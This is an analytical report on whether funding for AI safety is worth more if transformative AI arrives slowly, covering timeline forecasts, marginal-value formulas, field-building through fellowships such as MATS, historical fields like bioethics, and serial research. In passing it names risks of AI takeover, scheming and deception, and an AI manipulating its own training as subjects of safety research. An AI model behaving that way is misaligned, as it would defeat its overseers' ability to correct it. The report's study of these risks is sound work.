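# Is Money for AI Safety Worth More if AI Progress Is Slow?

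## The question: in which world does a safety dollar do more?

AI safety is the technical research, policy work and institution-building that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, for instance by taking power from humans. Philanthropists pay for a good part of it, and they have to choose what to fund without knowing how long they have before transformative AI, which is AI capable enough to change civilisation. Estimates of how long it will take to arrive are called "timelines". In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals that its makers did not want) and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Other forecasters use different thresholds.

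Would an extra dollar do more good if transformative AI came soon or if it came late? The case for late is that slow progress gives long-term work time to have an effect. A student who gets a grant this year may run a research group in eight years, and a treaty can take even longer to work. Neither helps much if AI transforms the world in 2028. The case for soon is that slow progress also gives others time to start funding safety. Given another decade, governments, AI companies and far larger donors would presumably pay for the same work, and one more dollar would add little. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note it describes as rough, Forethought argues that longer timelines let the safety community's money, researchers and knowledge compound, but also make it more likely that the world will deal with the danger without that community's help.

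In this report, a fast world is one where transformative AI arrives within about five years, and a slow world is one where it takes about a decade or more. A world in between would have some features of each.

### Pace, arrival and takeoff

"Slow AI" can refer to three quantities that need not move together. The first is the pace of progress, or how quickly AI systems are improving now. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The second is the arrival date, when AI crosses some chosen threshold. It depends on the pace and on the distance left, which nobody knows how to measure. The third is the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human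 level to far beyond it. Takeoff can be quick or gradual whatever the arrival date.

The three do not always move together. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast arrival dates slightly earlier. In the same update it changed its model to reflect that a company must train a new AI system before it benefits from better software, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

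Arrival dates and takeoff speed both matter to funders. The arrival date sets how long a scholarship or a new institute has to mature. Takeoff speed sets how long governments have to react once the danger is clear, and it may also determine what money can buy. Forethought suggests that a slow takeoff could include a long period when funders can pay for roughly human-level AI systems, under human control, to do safety research. Funders could expand that workforce much faster than a human one because they would not have to find or train each new worker.

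Most people expect late arrival to go with slow takeoff, and Forethought gives two reasons. First, AI could speed up its own development through three loops: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and expanding chip production. The software loop can run quickly because it needs no new factories, while chip production needs plants and machinery. Forethought expects AI to take over the faster loops earlier, so an early takeoff would probably rely on software and be fast, while a late one would rely more on building chip plants, which is slow. Second, if each gain in intelligence is difficult, expensive or time-consuming, AI will take longer both to reach the threshold and to improve beyond it. This second reason applies only if difficulty is what holds AI back. If AI comes late because of a recession or a moratorium, the delay is little evidence of how hard the remaining steps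 are.

### What a dollar is worth

Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a resource if a given scenario happens, setting aside how likely that scenario is. Which scenario offers more leverage depends on the resource. Forethought finds it plausible that a researcher or policymaker who already knows the field and can start today has more leverage if AI companies fully automate their research by the end of 2027 than if they do so by 2035. It leans towards the view that funders have more leverage in the 2035 scenario. In the 2027 scenario, a lack of people would probably limit safety work more than a lack of money, and a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in the time available.

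The marginal value of money is the good done by one more dollar, given everything that people already spend. Effective altruists, who try to work out where donations do the most good, commonly split it into factors. Let S be the good that would come from solving the whole problem and x the total effort going into it. Let T be tractability: the share of the problem that extra effort solves, relative to the proportion by which effort grows. One more dollar raises the total by the proportion 1/x, so its marginal value m is

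m = S × T × (1/x)

The factor 1/x is neglectedness. It is large when few others work on a problem and shrinks as more people join, an effect called crowding. The two opening claims are about T and x. "Slow progress leaves time" means that T is higher in slow worlds, because a funder can choose projects that need ten years. "Slow progress lets everyone else arrive" means that x is higher there. S can also differ, since a civilisation that gets through the arrival of AI may have better prospects in one world than in the other.

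A funder does not know which world is the real one, and so has to weight each by its probability p:

value of a dollar aimed at a scenario = p × m

To take made-up numbers, suppose a donor thinks there is a 70% chance that AI progress is slow and a 30% chance that it is fast. A $10 million grant for slow-world work would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points if progress is slow and do nothing if it is fast. The same sum spent on fast-world work would cut the risk by 0.06 points if progress is fast and do nothing if it is slow. The slow-world grant cuts the risk by an expected 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 points and the fast-world grant by 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018 points, so the donor should fund the fast-world work even though the fast world is less likely. The slow-world grant would be better if the fast-world grant's effect in a fast world were less than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the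 slow-world grant's effect in a slow world.

Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from confusing the probability that AI arrives at a given time (p) with that probability multiplied by how much arrival then would matter (p × m). People who worry about AI focus on the next few years because arrival then has a decent chance of happening and would matter enormously. More conservative people reply that arrival in ten to twenty years is more likely, and Ord's own estimates support both views.

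Most grants are useful in more than one world, so the donor adds up p × m over all the scenarios. Ord does this for a book, which he estimates needs about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to come later. But he also notes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This raises the value of work that has an immediate effect, sometimes by more than the risk of finishing too late lowers the value of slower work.

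### Why progress might be slow

How much a dollar does in a slow world depends a good deal on what made it slow.

AI may be so hard to develop that present methods fail to reach the threshold and researchers need new ideas. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no transformers, the network design beneath today's language models, and another nine years could bring changes as large. Safety techniques that fit today's systems might be of little use by then, while trained people and working institutions would keep more of their value. Forethought adds that the current approach might be unusually safe, because models learn from human text and acquire a deep understanding of human values early in training. Whatever replaces it might need safety research more. In this kind of slow world, takeoff is probably slow too, for the common-cause reason above.

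Investors may also lose patience. Frontier AI depends on enormous spending on chips and data centres, so a crash would slow it even if the technical prospects were good. Ord imagines a bubble bursting and bankrupting overextended first-movers, while Forethought describes an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. Forethought expects the safety community to be fairly rich by 2027 because of its stakes in AI companies, so a crash would hurt its finances too. Donors who hold such shares in order to have more money if AI comes fast, a strategy called mission hedging, would lose money in this scenario. Governments and new donors might also lose interest. Ord warns that people could come to see ideas about AI risk as discredited after years without the promised upheaval. The crowding claim looks weakest here, because less money would go to the same problem and each dollar would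 do more.

Progress may instead be slow because companies and governments deliberately hold AI back. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that collective action of this kind would lengthen timelines. Governments that have agreed to restrain AI have presumably noticed the danger, so public money for safety is more likely here than after a crash, and the crowding claim looks strongest. But if chips pile up during a moratorium and several developers wait just below the permitted limit, takeoff could still be very fast once the limit is lifted.

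Restraint also exposes a gap in the formula, which takes the probability of each world as given. Some grants, such as those that pay for work on verifying a treaty, aim to make the slow world more likely. If such a grant shifts probability Δp from the fast world to the slow one, it gains

Δp × (V_slow − V_fast)

where V is how well things can be expected to go in each world. Forethought thinks that the overall risk of AI takeover is quite likely lower on longer timelines, which pushes the difference above zero, though other dangers enter V too. A donor can therefore believe that a dollar does little good once the slow world is here and still want to spend it on getting there.

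### The forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts run from next year to the middle of the century, so neither world is far-fetched. Two forecasts draw on larger groups than Ord's and the AI Futures Project's. One is from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions; the figure below comes from its list of questions on AGI (artificial general intelligence) as of July 2026. The other is from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at prediction. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares its definition of AGI with those of other forecasters.

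| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
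| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system": must, among other tests, pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car by robot | October 2032 |
| Ord | 2026 | Could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, in Lee | April–May 2026 | Beats top-tenth experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

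*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the Institute's median date for AGI as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and the superforecasters' figure as 2047.

The forecasts differ partly because they use different thresholds. An AI that replaces one company's research staff could exist for some time before science as a whole moves twice as fast. But Top-Expert-Dominating AI and the Institute's AGI are fairly similar, and the forecasts for them are still about two decades apart.

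Lifland and colleagues' figures are also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they leave out one of the three ways a slow world could come about. If a donor thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, their overall probability should be 45%.

The early dates have moved a lot within one year, so it is unclear how far to trust them. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about 2030 until the November update and is now 2027. METR's report on Anthropic was the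 largest cause of Lifland's shift. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Under AI Futures Project's most aggressive model, an acceleration as large as the one the group now infers from the report had less than a 4% chance. AI may be moving faster than the forecasters expected, or the inference may be off, and outsiders cannot yet tell which. Mowshowitz thinks the direction of the update is right but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

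Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) has the best recent evidence for a slower world. It compares OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI with forecasts of how long a task AI can complete. Real research work is messier than benchmark problems, and the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time in that work grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

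Forecasts of late dates also have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The Institute also finished its survey in May, six months before METR's report. These are both reasons to move the Institute's median earlier, though we can't tell how far from 18 months of forecasting errors.

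Under the formula, a donor who shares Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, and treats everything later as slow, should aim at the fast world only if a dollar does more than four times as much good there. A donor persuaded by the November forecasts, who puts four in five on the fast world, should aim at the slow world only if a dollar does more than four times as much good there. The break-even ratio of fast-world to slow-world value is therefore sixteen times higher for the first donor than for the second. Unless the value of a marginal dollar differs more than fourfold between the two worlds, these donors should aim at different worlds.

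## Field-building: how early spending turns into more people later

Field-building is spending that creates researchers, organisations and institutions, which then do safety work or attract more people to it. It accounts for much of the case that money is worth more if AI progress is slow, because slow progress gives people who start this year time to train others, who can train more in turn. If progress is fast, the people who start this year would do most of their work as beginners.

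### From a grant to a research group

Such a grant can pay for places in MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones. MATS offers each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for a 12-week programme, plus housing, meals and travel (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*). Funding 100 fellows would cost a donor at least $2.7 million. A foundation has to approve the grant first, which can be slow. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. These grantmakers often pass over promising projects because they don't have time to look at them.

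Twelve weeks of training rarely produce someone who can work alone. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, some of whom thought three months too short even to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. First papers also tend to come well after the programme ends, judging by a 2025 survey of former MATS fellows. In an analysis by MATS (2026), 33% and 40% of respondents from the two newest cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 64% to 100% in earlier cohorts. Each cohort had only 4 to 20 respondents, so the percentages are imprecise.

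The last step is from researcher to supervisor or founder. Some people get there quickly. About a tenth of MATS's 446 fellows have co-founded a safety start-up, and one of those companies, Apollo Research, opened in 2023 and had about 19 staff two years later. The ordinary route is slower. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, writes that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out, and that the work often requires an apprenticeship with a scarce mentor. Kidd gives this as the reason MATS prefers to speed up people who are already heading into the field. There is no good published average for the whole process, but two years looks like the fastest case, and five to ten years seems more normal for someone who starts as a student.

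The length of that apprenticeship largely determines how fast a field can grow. Suppose each supervisor takes on two juniors at a time, half of them stay in the field, and a junior needs four years to become a supervisor. The number of supervisors then doubles every four years, or grows 19% a year. If the apprenticeship takes three years, the rate is 26%, and if it takes eight, it is 9%. These inputs are invented, but they show why a funder cannot make a field grow arbitrarily fast by spending more. Money can immediately fund more places for juniors, but it does much less to shorten their training.

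Some field-building takes even longer to produce results. Forethought's examples are outreach to school and college students and support for candidates for state or junior national office, who may later move up to more powerful posts. Both are worth far more if AI companies fully automate their research in 2035 or 2045 than if they do so in 2027.

### Which work belongs early

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, July 2014) is an early account of why timing matters. One reason to wait is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one type of AI safer may find that the danger came from another type, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. The same amount of work done later would have been better aimed.

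Against this Ord sets several reasons to act early:

- Course setting means working out the right direction and moving to it. A movement that is heading the wrong way loses more the longer it carries on.
- Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that cost little to keep up, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. It also includes lowering the chance that the movement collapses.
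- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money, raising funds or recruiting people.

He adds serial depth, the fact that some work has to be done in sequence, but is least sure of its size.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that an hour spent on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended focusing more on course setting, self-improvement and growth for a decade, and doing more of the research on specific risks afterwards. Nearsightedness matters least for flexible resources such as money, influence and committed supporters, because people can decide later how to use them.

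The argument depends on how much time is left. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI, a somewhat different threshold, is now 2038, but twelve years have passed since 2014. On his own reasoning, the balance should by now have shifted somewhat from recruitment towards research. A donor who expects AI by 2029 has little reason to recruit students, while one who expects it in 2050 has about as much time as Ord expected to have in 2014.

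People disagree about whether funders used those twelve years well. In 2026 an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum invited readers to revisit the copy posted there by the Global Priorities Project, and asked whether the movement should have put more into money, power and general skills. One reader replied that the movement still had too little talent and power for big problems, and that resources had several times been pulled out of programmes that were growing well.

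### Compounding, and the market as a rival

Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown 10% to 25% a year and thinks a similar pace could plausibly continue for another ten or twenty years. These rates are for a wider movement than AI safety, but they give a range to work with. If a field grows at a rate g, one unit of capacity becomes (1 + g)^t units after t years. The table shows this for 2, 9 and 19 years, roughly the time to Forethought's scenarios of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The last row shows how much the same sum would grow if a donor invested it in shares at an assumed 5% a year after inflation, where Ord assumed "a few percent".

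| One unit becomes | After 2 years | After 9 years | After 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field growing 10% a year | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Field growing 25% a year | 1.6 | 7.5 | 69 |
| Shares returning 5% a year | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Field-building is a reason to give early only if it grows faster than the market, since a donor who waits can invest the money and spend it later. After two years, field-building is ahead of investing by 10% to 40%, a lead that a bad grant could easily wipe out. After nine years it is ahead by a factor of 1.5 to 4.8, and after nineteen by a factor of 2.4 to 27. In its simplest form, the compounding argument is that early money is worth more if AI progress is slow because this lead has longer to grow.

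But the table starts the clock on the day of the grant, and trainees take years to become people who can train others. If that takes d years, the dollar grows only for t − d years, and it overtakes an investment with return r once

t > d × ln(1 + g) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + r)]

With a three-year delay and a 5% market return, field-building takes about six years to beat investing in shares if the field grows 10% a year, and about four years if it grows 25%. With a five-year delay, it takes about ten years at 10% growth and six and a half at 25%. In a fast world there are at most five years, so field-building does worse than saving in three of these four cases.

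The comparison is a little unfair to field-building, because money in shares does no research until someone spends it on people. If nobody has trained those people, the saver will face the shortage that Forethought expects in its 2027 scenario. But the calculation also overstates the grant's effect by counting the whole field's growth rate, when some of that growth would have happened without the grant. How much would have happened anyway is a central question in the crowding argument.

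The high rate also cannot last forever. Ord expected a movement to grow by double digits until it had reached the people easiest to interest, and then to level off. He thought an early hour of movement-building could produce a hundred later hours. Even at 25% a year, a hundredfold gain takes 21 years, and at 10% it takes 48, so his guess holds only if the wait is very long or growth is faster than Forethought's range.

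### How fast the field is growing

Organisations devoted to AI safety had very roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. They had about 400 in 2022, which implies growth of 40% a year, though technical staff have grown by only about 21% a year since 2010. If the field grew by 25% a year from 2025, it would have about 8,200 people after nine years and 76,000 after nineteen, though it might well have run out of interested people by then.

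Parts of the headcount are guesses. It leaves out many university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and it includes staff at institutes that also do other work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the field lacks a reasonably reliable estimate for 2026, and treats a 2023 count as the last high-quality one.

Research papers are easier to count, and their number has grown much faster. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%), more than doubling each year on average. Silva counted only work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. *Brainrot* (2026), which uses a broader definition and a smaller set of leading AI conferences,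 counts about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, an increase of about 50% a year. Part of this increase came from the conferences accepting more papers, since safety's share rose only from about 9% to about 12%.

Both paper counts have grown faster than the headcount, so much of the new research must come from people outside the dedicated organisations, in universities and company research groups. This is good for the field, but it makes it harder to credit donors for the field's growth.

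### Where the trainees go

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. The usual claim is that four in five fellows stay in the field. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in safety or security, and *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Chris Clay's analysis of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, finds the same share.

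If that rate held for the class of 2026, it would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to a field that employed about 1,100 in 2025. Employers could not absorb that many. The organisations MATS Research interviewed have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so they mainly hire people who need little supervision. So either the retention rate will fall as numbers rise, or "working in AI safety" includes much more than jobs at safety organisations. Some fellows also go through more than one programme, so there are fewer new people than places.

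The data behind the 80% are weak. Clay later explained that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and was "eyeballing it a bit". The MATS survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to respond. The survey's tables show 83% to 100% of respondents in every cohort at an AI safety organisation, while its written summary gives 50% to 80% or more. In one cohort, 94% are at a safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, so the categories must overlap. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that some programmes give different placement rates on different pages of their websites.

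The lack of a comparison group is a more serious gap. A programme that turns away most applicants picks people who are already able and keen, and many would have entered the field anyway. MATS has trained 446 fellows. If 80% work in safety and 60% would have done so without the programme, it added about 90 people to the field, not 360. Nobody knows the true share who would have entered without it. Clay asked in January 2024 for someone to estimate it, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no sign that anyone had.

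Kidd prefers speeding people up, but a programme that brings someone into the field a year sooner adds about one year of work, whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2045. Persuading someone who would never have joined adds all the years until AI arrives, so persuasion gains far more from slow progress. There is also the least evidence for this kind of effect.

AI may also change the value of trained people. The organisations MATS Research interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, because AI systems will do more of it. They expect judgment about which research to pursue, and the ability to direct AI systems, to become more valuable. If they are right, a grant that keeps ten researchers in the field until they are senior is better than one that gives a hundred people a first fellowship. MATS trains researchers and asks donors for money, so it has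 an interest here, but its finding that seniors are the bottleneck doesn't obviously favour a programme for beginners.

### What earlier donors got

Donors have built fields before. Luke Muehlhauser looked at several cases to inform the AI work of Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he found that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, often work.

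Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. New treatments such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised ethical questions that American doctors' organisations mostly avoided. Philosophers and theologians took them up, and philanthropists paid for institutes where they could do so full time. The Hastings Center opened in 1969, partly with Rockefeller money, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they had bioethicists to call on. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did.

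Muehlhauser estimates that building bioethics cost $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks the funders "got lucky" in how much it changed. They were lucky partly because doctors had not already filled the role. In Britain and the Netherlands, where medical societies kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists had much less influence. Early spending on a field earns an outsized return when the field fills a role before anyone else does, so the return depends on how long the role stays open. Slow AI progress can therefore reduce a donor's return, because others have more time to fill the role first.

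Geriatric medicine is a more typical example of what field-building costs. From the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation paid for centres, training and research, and by 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without this funding, but he finds it hard to say how efficient the spending was.

Both cases took more than a decade, which supports the view that field-building is most useful if AI progress is slow. They are weaker evidence of how often field-building succeeds, because Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled AI safety and had good sources, and fields that failed early leave few histories. He also calls most of his write-ups quick and impressionistic.

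### Stalls, drift and missed dates

Muehlhauser did include two fields that barely grew. Cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, had preserved only about 250 people by the mid-2010s, after half a century. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, had attracted little money or scientific interest since the 1980s. The simplest explanation is that the ideas may not work. But Muehlhauser suspects that the advocates also hurt themselves by courting the public before doing much technical work, and by disparaging scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. AI safety looks less exposed to this because scientists in neighbouring fields are accepting its work. In Silva's data, 97% of safety papers appeared at mainstream machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

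Acceptance brings a different risk, that the field drifts from its original aims. Ord warned that rapid growth could change a movement's core values, and a field that triples in a few years takes in many people who came for other reasons. Silva found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with four topics closely tied to catastrophic risk: control (keeping an AI system in check even if it is misaligned), scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training made up 72%. These figures are weak evidence of drift, because the classifier gave each paper a single main topic, interpretability may also help prevent catastrophes, and safety groups publish much of their work on catastrophic risk outside conferences. What counts as drift also depends on what one thinks the field is for, and Silva's own complaint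 is that it defines safety too narrowly to include harm to Black people.

Individuals can also drift away from safety work. In its 2024 survey, MATS listed three alumni who worked on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model is first trained on vast amounts of data. Three is a small number, but the survey may have missed others, since people who have left safety work have little reason to respond to a safety programme.

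Ord fears a loss of credibility if the promised upheaval fails to come. This risk matters most to the argument about timing because slow progress would cause it. If the upheaval hasn't come by 2032, students who joined because of a 2027 forecast may leave, officials may stop returning calls, and donors may feel misled. Slow progress could therefore lower the growth rate that makes early giving attractive when progress is slow.

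Forethought accepts that a movement can fizzle out, drift or lose its resources, but says one can adjust the growth rate to account for this. If a field grows at a rate g and has a chance q each year of losing everything, its expected annual growth factor is (1 + g)(1 − q). A field that grows 10% a year therefore does worse in expectation than shares with a 5% return once q passes 4.5%. At 25% growth, the threshold is 16%. So even a modest risk of collapse should worry a donor who expects 10% growth, while one who expects 25% can mostly ignore it.

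A constant yearly risk is the wrong model for a missed prediction, however, because the disappointment would hit everyone at once. Suppose it makes the field lose half its people some time in the next nine years. At 10% annual growth, one unit of capacity would become 1.2, compared with 1.6 if the money were invested in shares. At 25% growth, it would still become 3.7. Investing in shares now does better only at the slower growth rate, but that rate is also more likely if AI progress is slow.

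Funders can lower the risk as well as account for it. They can give recruits a range of dates instead of a single year, so that an uneventful 2028 doesn't contradict what recruits were told. They can fund some solid technical research early, which Ord thought might give the field the standing to attract mainstream academics. They can also pay for criticism of the work they fund. In the 1970s, American conservatives financed law firms to counter liberal ones, with poor results. In 1980, Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation explaining that the firms worked by region when they should have specialised by issue, relied on local businesses that dropped their principles when money was at stake, and chased short-term wins. By the 1990s the foundations had moved their money, and two new firms, founded in 1989 and 1991, were bringing important cases to the Supreme Court. The correction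 worked but took about ten years, so if AI safety may need one too, its funders have reason to commission a similar report now.

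## Research that has to be done in order

Field-building adds people to safety research, but more people speed up a project only if they can divide the work. If a funder can staff fifty teams, fifty independent year-long experiments take one year in total. A programme of five two-year steps, each of which needs the previous step's result, takes ten years at any budget.

The same rule covers programmes that mix the two. Let W be the total work in team-years, and C the length in years of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. C is the programme's serial depth. With N teams,

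time ≥ max(C, W/N)

Once N reaches W/C, further teams add nothing. The fifty experiments can absorb fifty teams, and the five-step programme can absorb one.

The five-step programme, if funded today, will have completed two steps if transformative AI arrives in five years, and all five if it arrives in ten. A donor who waits until 2034 can't have the result before 2044, even with a hundred times as much money. So money for serial research is worth more if AI progress is slow. Early donations also have some protection from crowding, because later donors can't make up the lost time. But a programme that can use only one team can't use much money. At an invented cost of $2 million a year, the whole programme costs $20 million.

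### Which safety research might be serial

Theory is the kind of safety research most often said to require work in sequence. Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, have argued for over a decade that controlling a very capable AI will take concepts nobody has yet, and that these have to be developed one after another. They point to mathematics and physics, where a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a generation trained in them finds better ones. One toy model from this camp assumes the work takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 can be done in parallel and the other 100 consist of four lines of thought that take 25 years each. If AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish, even if it also pays for the other 900 person-years. The numbers are invented, though, and the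 conclusion follows directly from the choice of 25 years.

New research agendas involve a shorter sequence of steps. Somebody has to find a problem worth studying and get a first result that others believe before many people can usefully join in.

AI models also come in sequence, and researchers can learn only so much about a model before it exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a leading plan for making very powerful AI safe, in which researchers would use each generation of AI agents to help show that the next is safe. The pace of this work depends on how fast companies build models. If AI progress is fast, there may well be as many generations as if it is slow, but researchers would have less time in each to find out what went wrong in the last.

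### Does adding researchers speed up science?

There is little evidence for long chains. Ord noted that examples from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most, far less than 25 years. By that measure, even the five-step programme above is fairly long. Science may differ from business, but few people have tried to measure by how much.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, rejects the assumption in standard economic growth models that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. A robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. A project can use only so many researchers at once because some experiments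 have to wait for earlier ones and people have to avoid repeating each other's work.

Trammell also thinks that ways of dividing up research have historically improved fast enough that progress was usually limited more by a shortage of researchers than by the need to do research in order. If so, most past science was less serial than it would have to be for the theorists' argument to hold. But he says this parameter has barely been studied. It is hard to measure because when a field slows down as it grows, the cause may be too many people working in parallel or a lack of easy problems left to solve. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when the extra agents stop helping.

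Trammell's argument is about AI development itself, which complicates the use of serial depth as a reason to favour slow worlds. If research in general is hard to divide, AI companies will also progress more slowly than one would expect from their growing workforce of AI researchers. The case for slow worlds needs safety research to be more serial than capabilities research, and nobody has measured that either. There is a reasonable argument that safety research is more serial, since companies can raise a benchmark score by trying many designs at once, while nobody has a benchmark for a missing concept.

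### Early research can go stale

A long chain of research is also vulnerable to changes in AI. Suppose each step of the five-step programme has a one-in-five chance of becoming irrelevant because AI has changed, and one irrelevant step makes the whole programme useless. The programme then has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of being useful. If fifty independent experiments each had the same one-in-five risk, about forty would still give useful results.

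Gavin Leech, a co-author of a review of AI safety research agendas, wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he joined the field. Views of the problem have changed too. In the 2010s many people thought humanity might have to solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) on the first try or face extinction, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Some researchers now think most of the work is done. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The article disagrees, but a ten-year theory programme begun in 2016 would be ending now, when some researchers no longer think the field needs it.

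Nobody seems to have counted how much safety research from before 2020 is still in use, but some of it clearly is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, dates from 2017 and is still a standard part of training. Bowkis and colleagues draw on a 2018 analysis of how measures fail once people optimise for them, and on a 2019 idea about how an AI might manipulate its own training. They also discuss debate, a 2018 proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, though they doubt it will work as it stands. The techniques for fixing specific faults are much more recent. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, described below, the methods that AI agents favoured for three common faults all came from papers published in 2023 or 2024.

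These examples are hand-picked and leave out the early work that people have forgotten, but they suggest that general methods and concepts last longer than fixes for particular systems. This is the best reply to the staleness objection, because the research most plausibly serial is theory, which depends least on today's models. Durability doesn't help if the theory was wrong from the start, and a theorist working far ahead of the technology has few ways to find out.

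### Handing unfinished work to AI

The other objection is that long research programmes can pay off even if AI progress is fast. In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argues that a research agenda can be useful even if people don't finish it. If AI systems become able to do research, humans can give them a half-built theory and tell them to complete it. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to work on. On this view, it makes sense to spend the last few years, or even months, before takeoff making as much progress as possible on theory that would otherwise take decades to develop.

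Readers of the post raised several difficulties. AI companies may not spend computing power on research agendas their leaders don't respect, although outsiders could pursue them if the best models stay publicly available for purchase. A mistaken theory could send the AI in the wrong direction. Work on theory also takes time away from work on today's systems or on policy. One reader accepted that half-finished work has some value but guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful.

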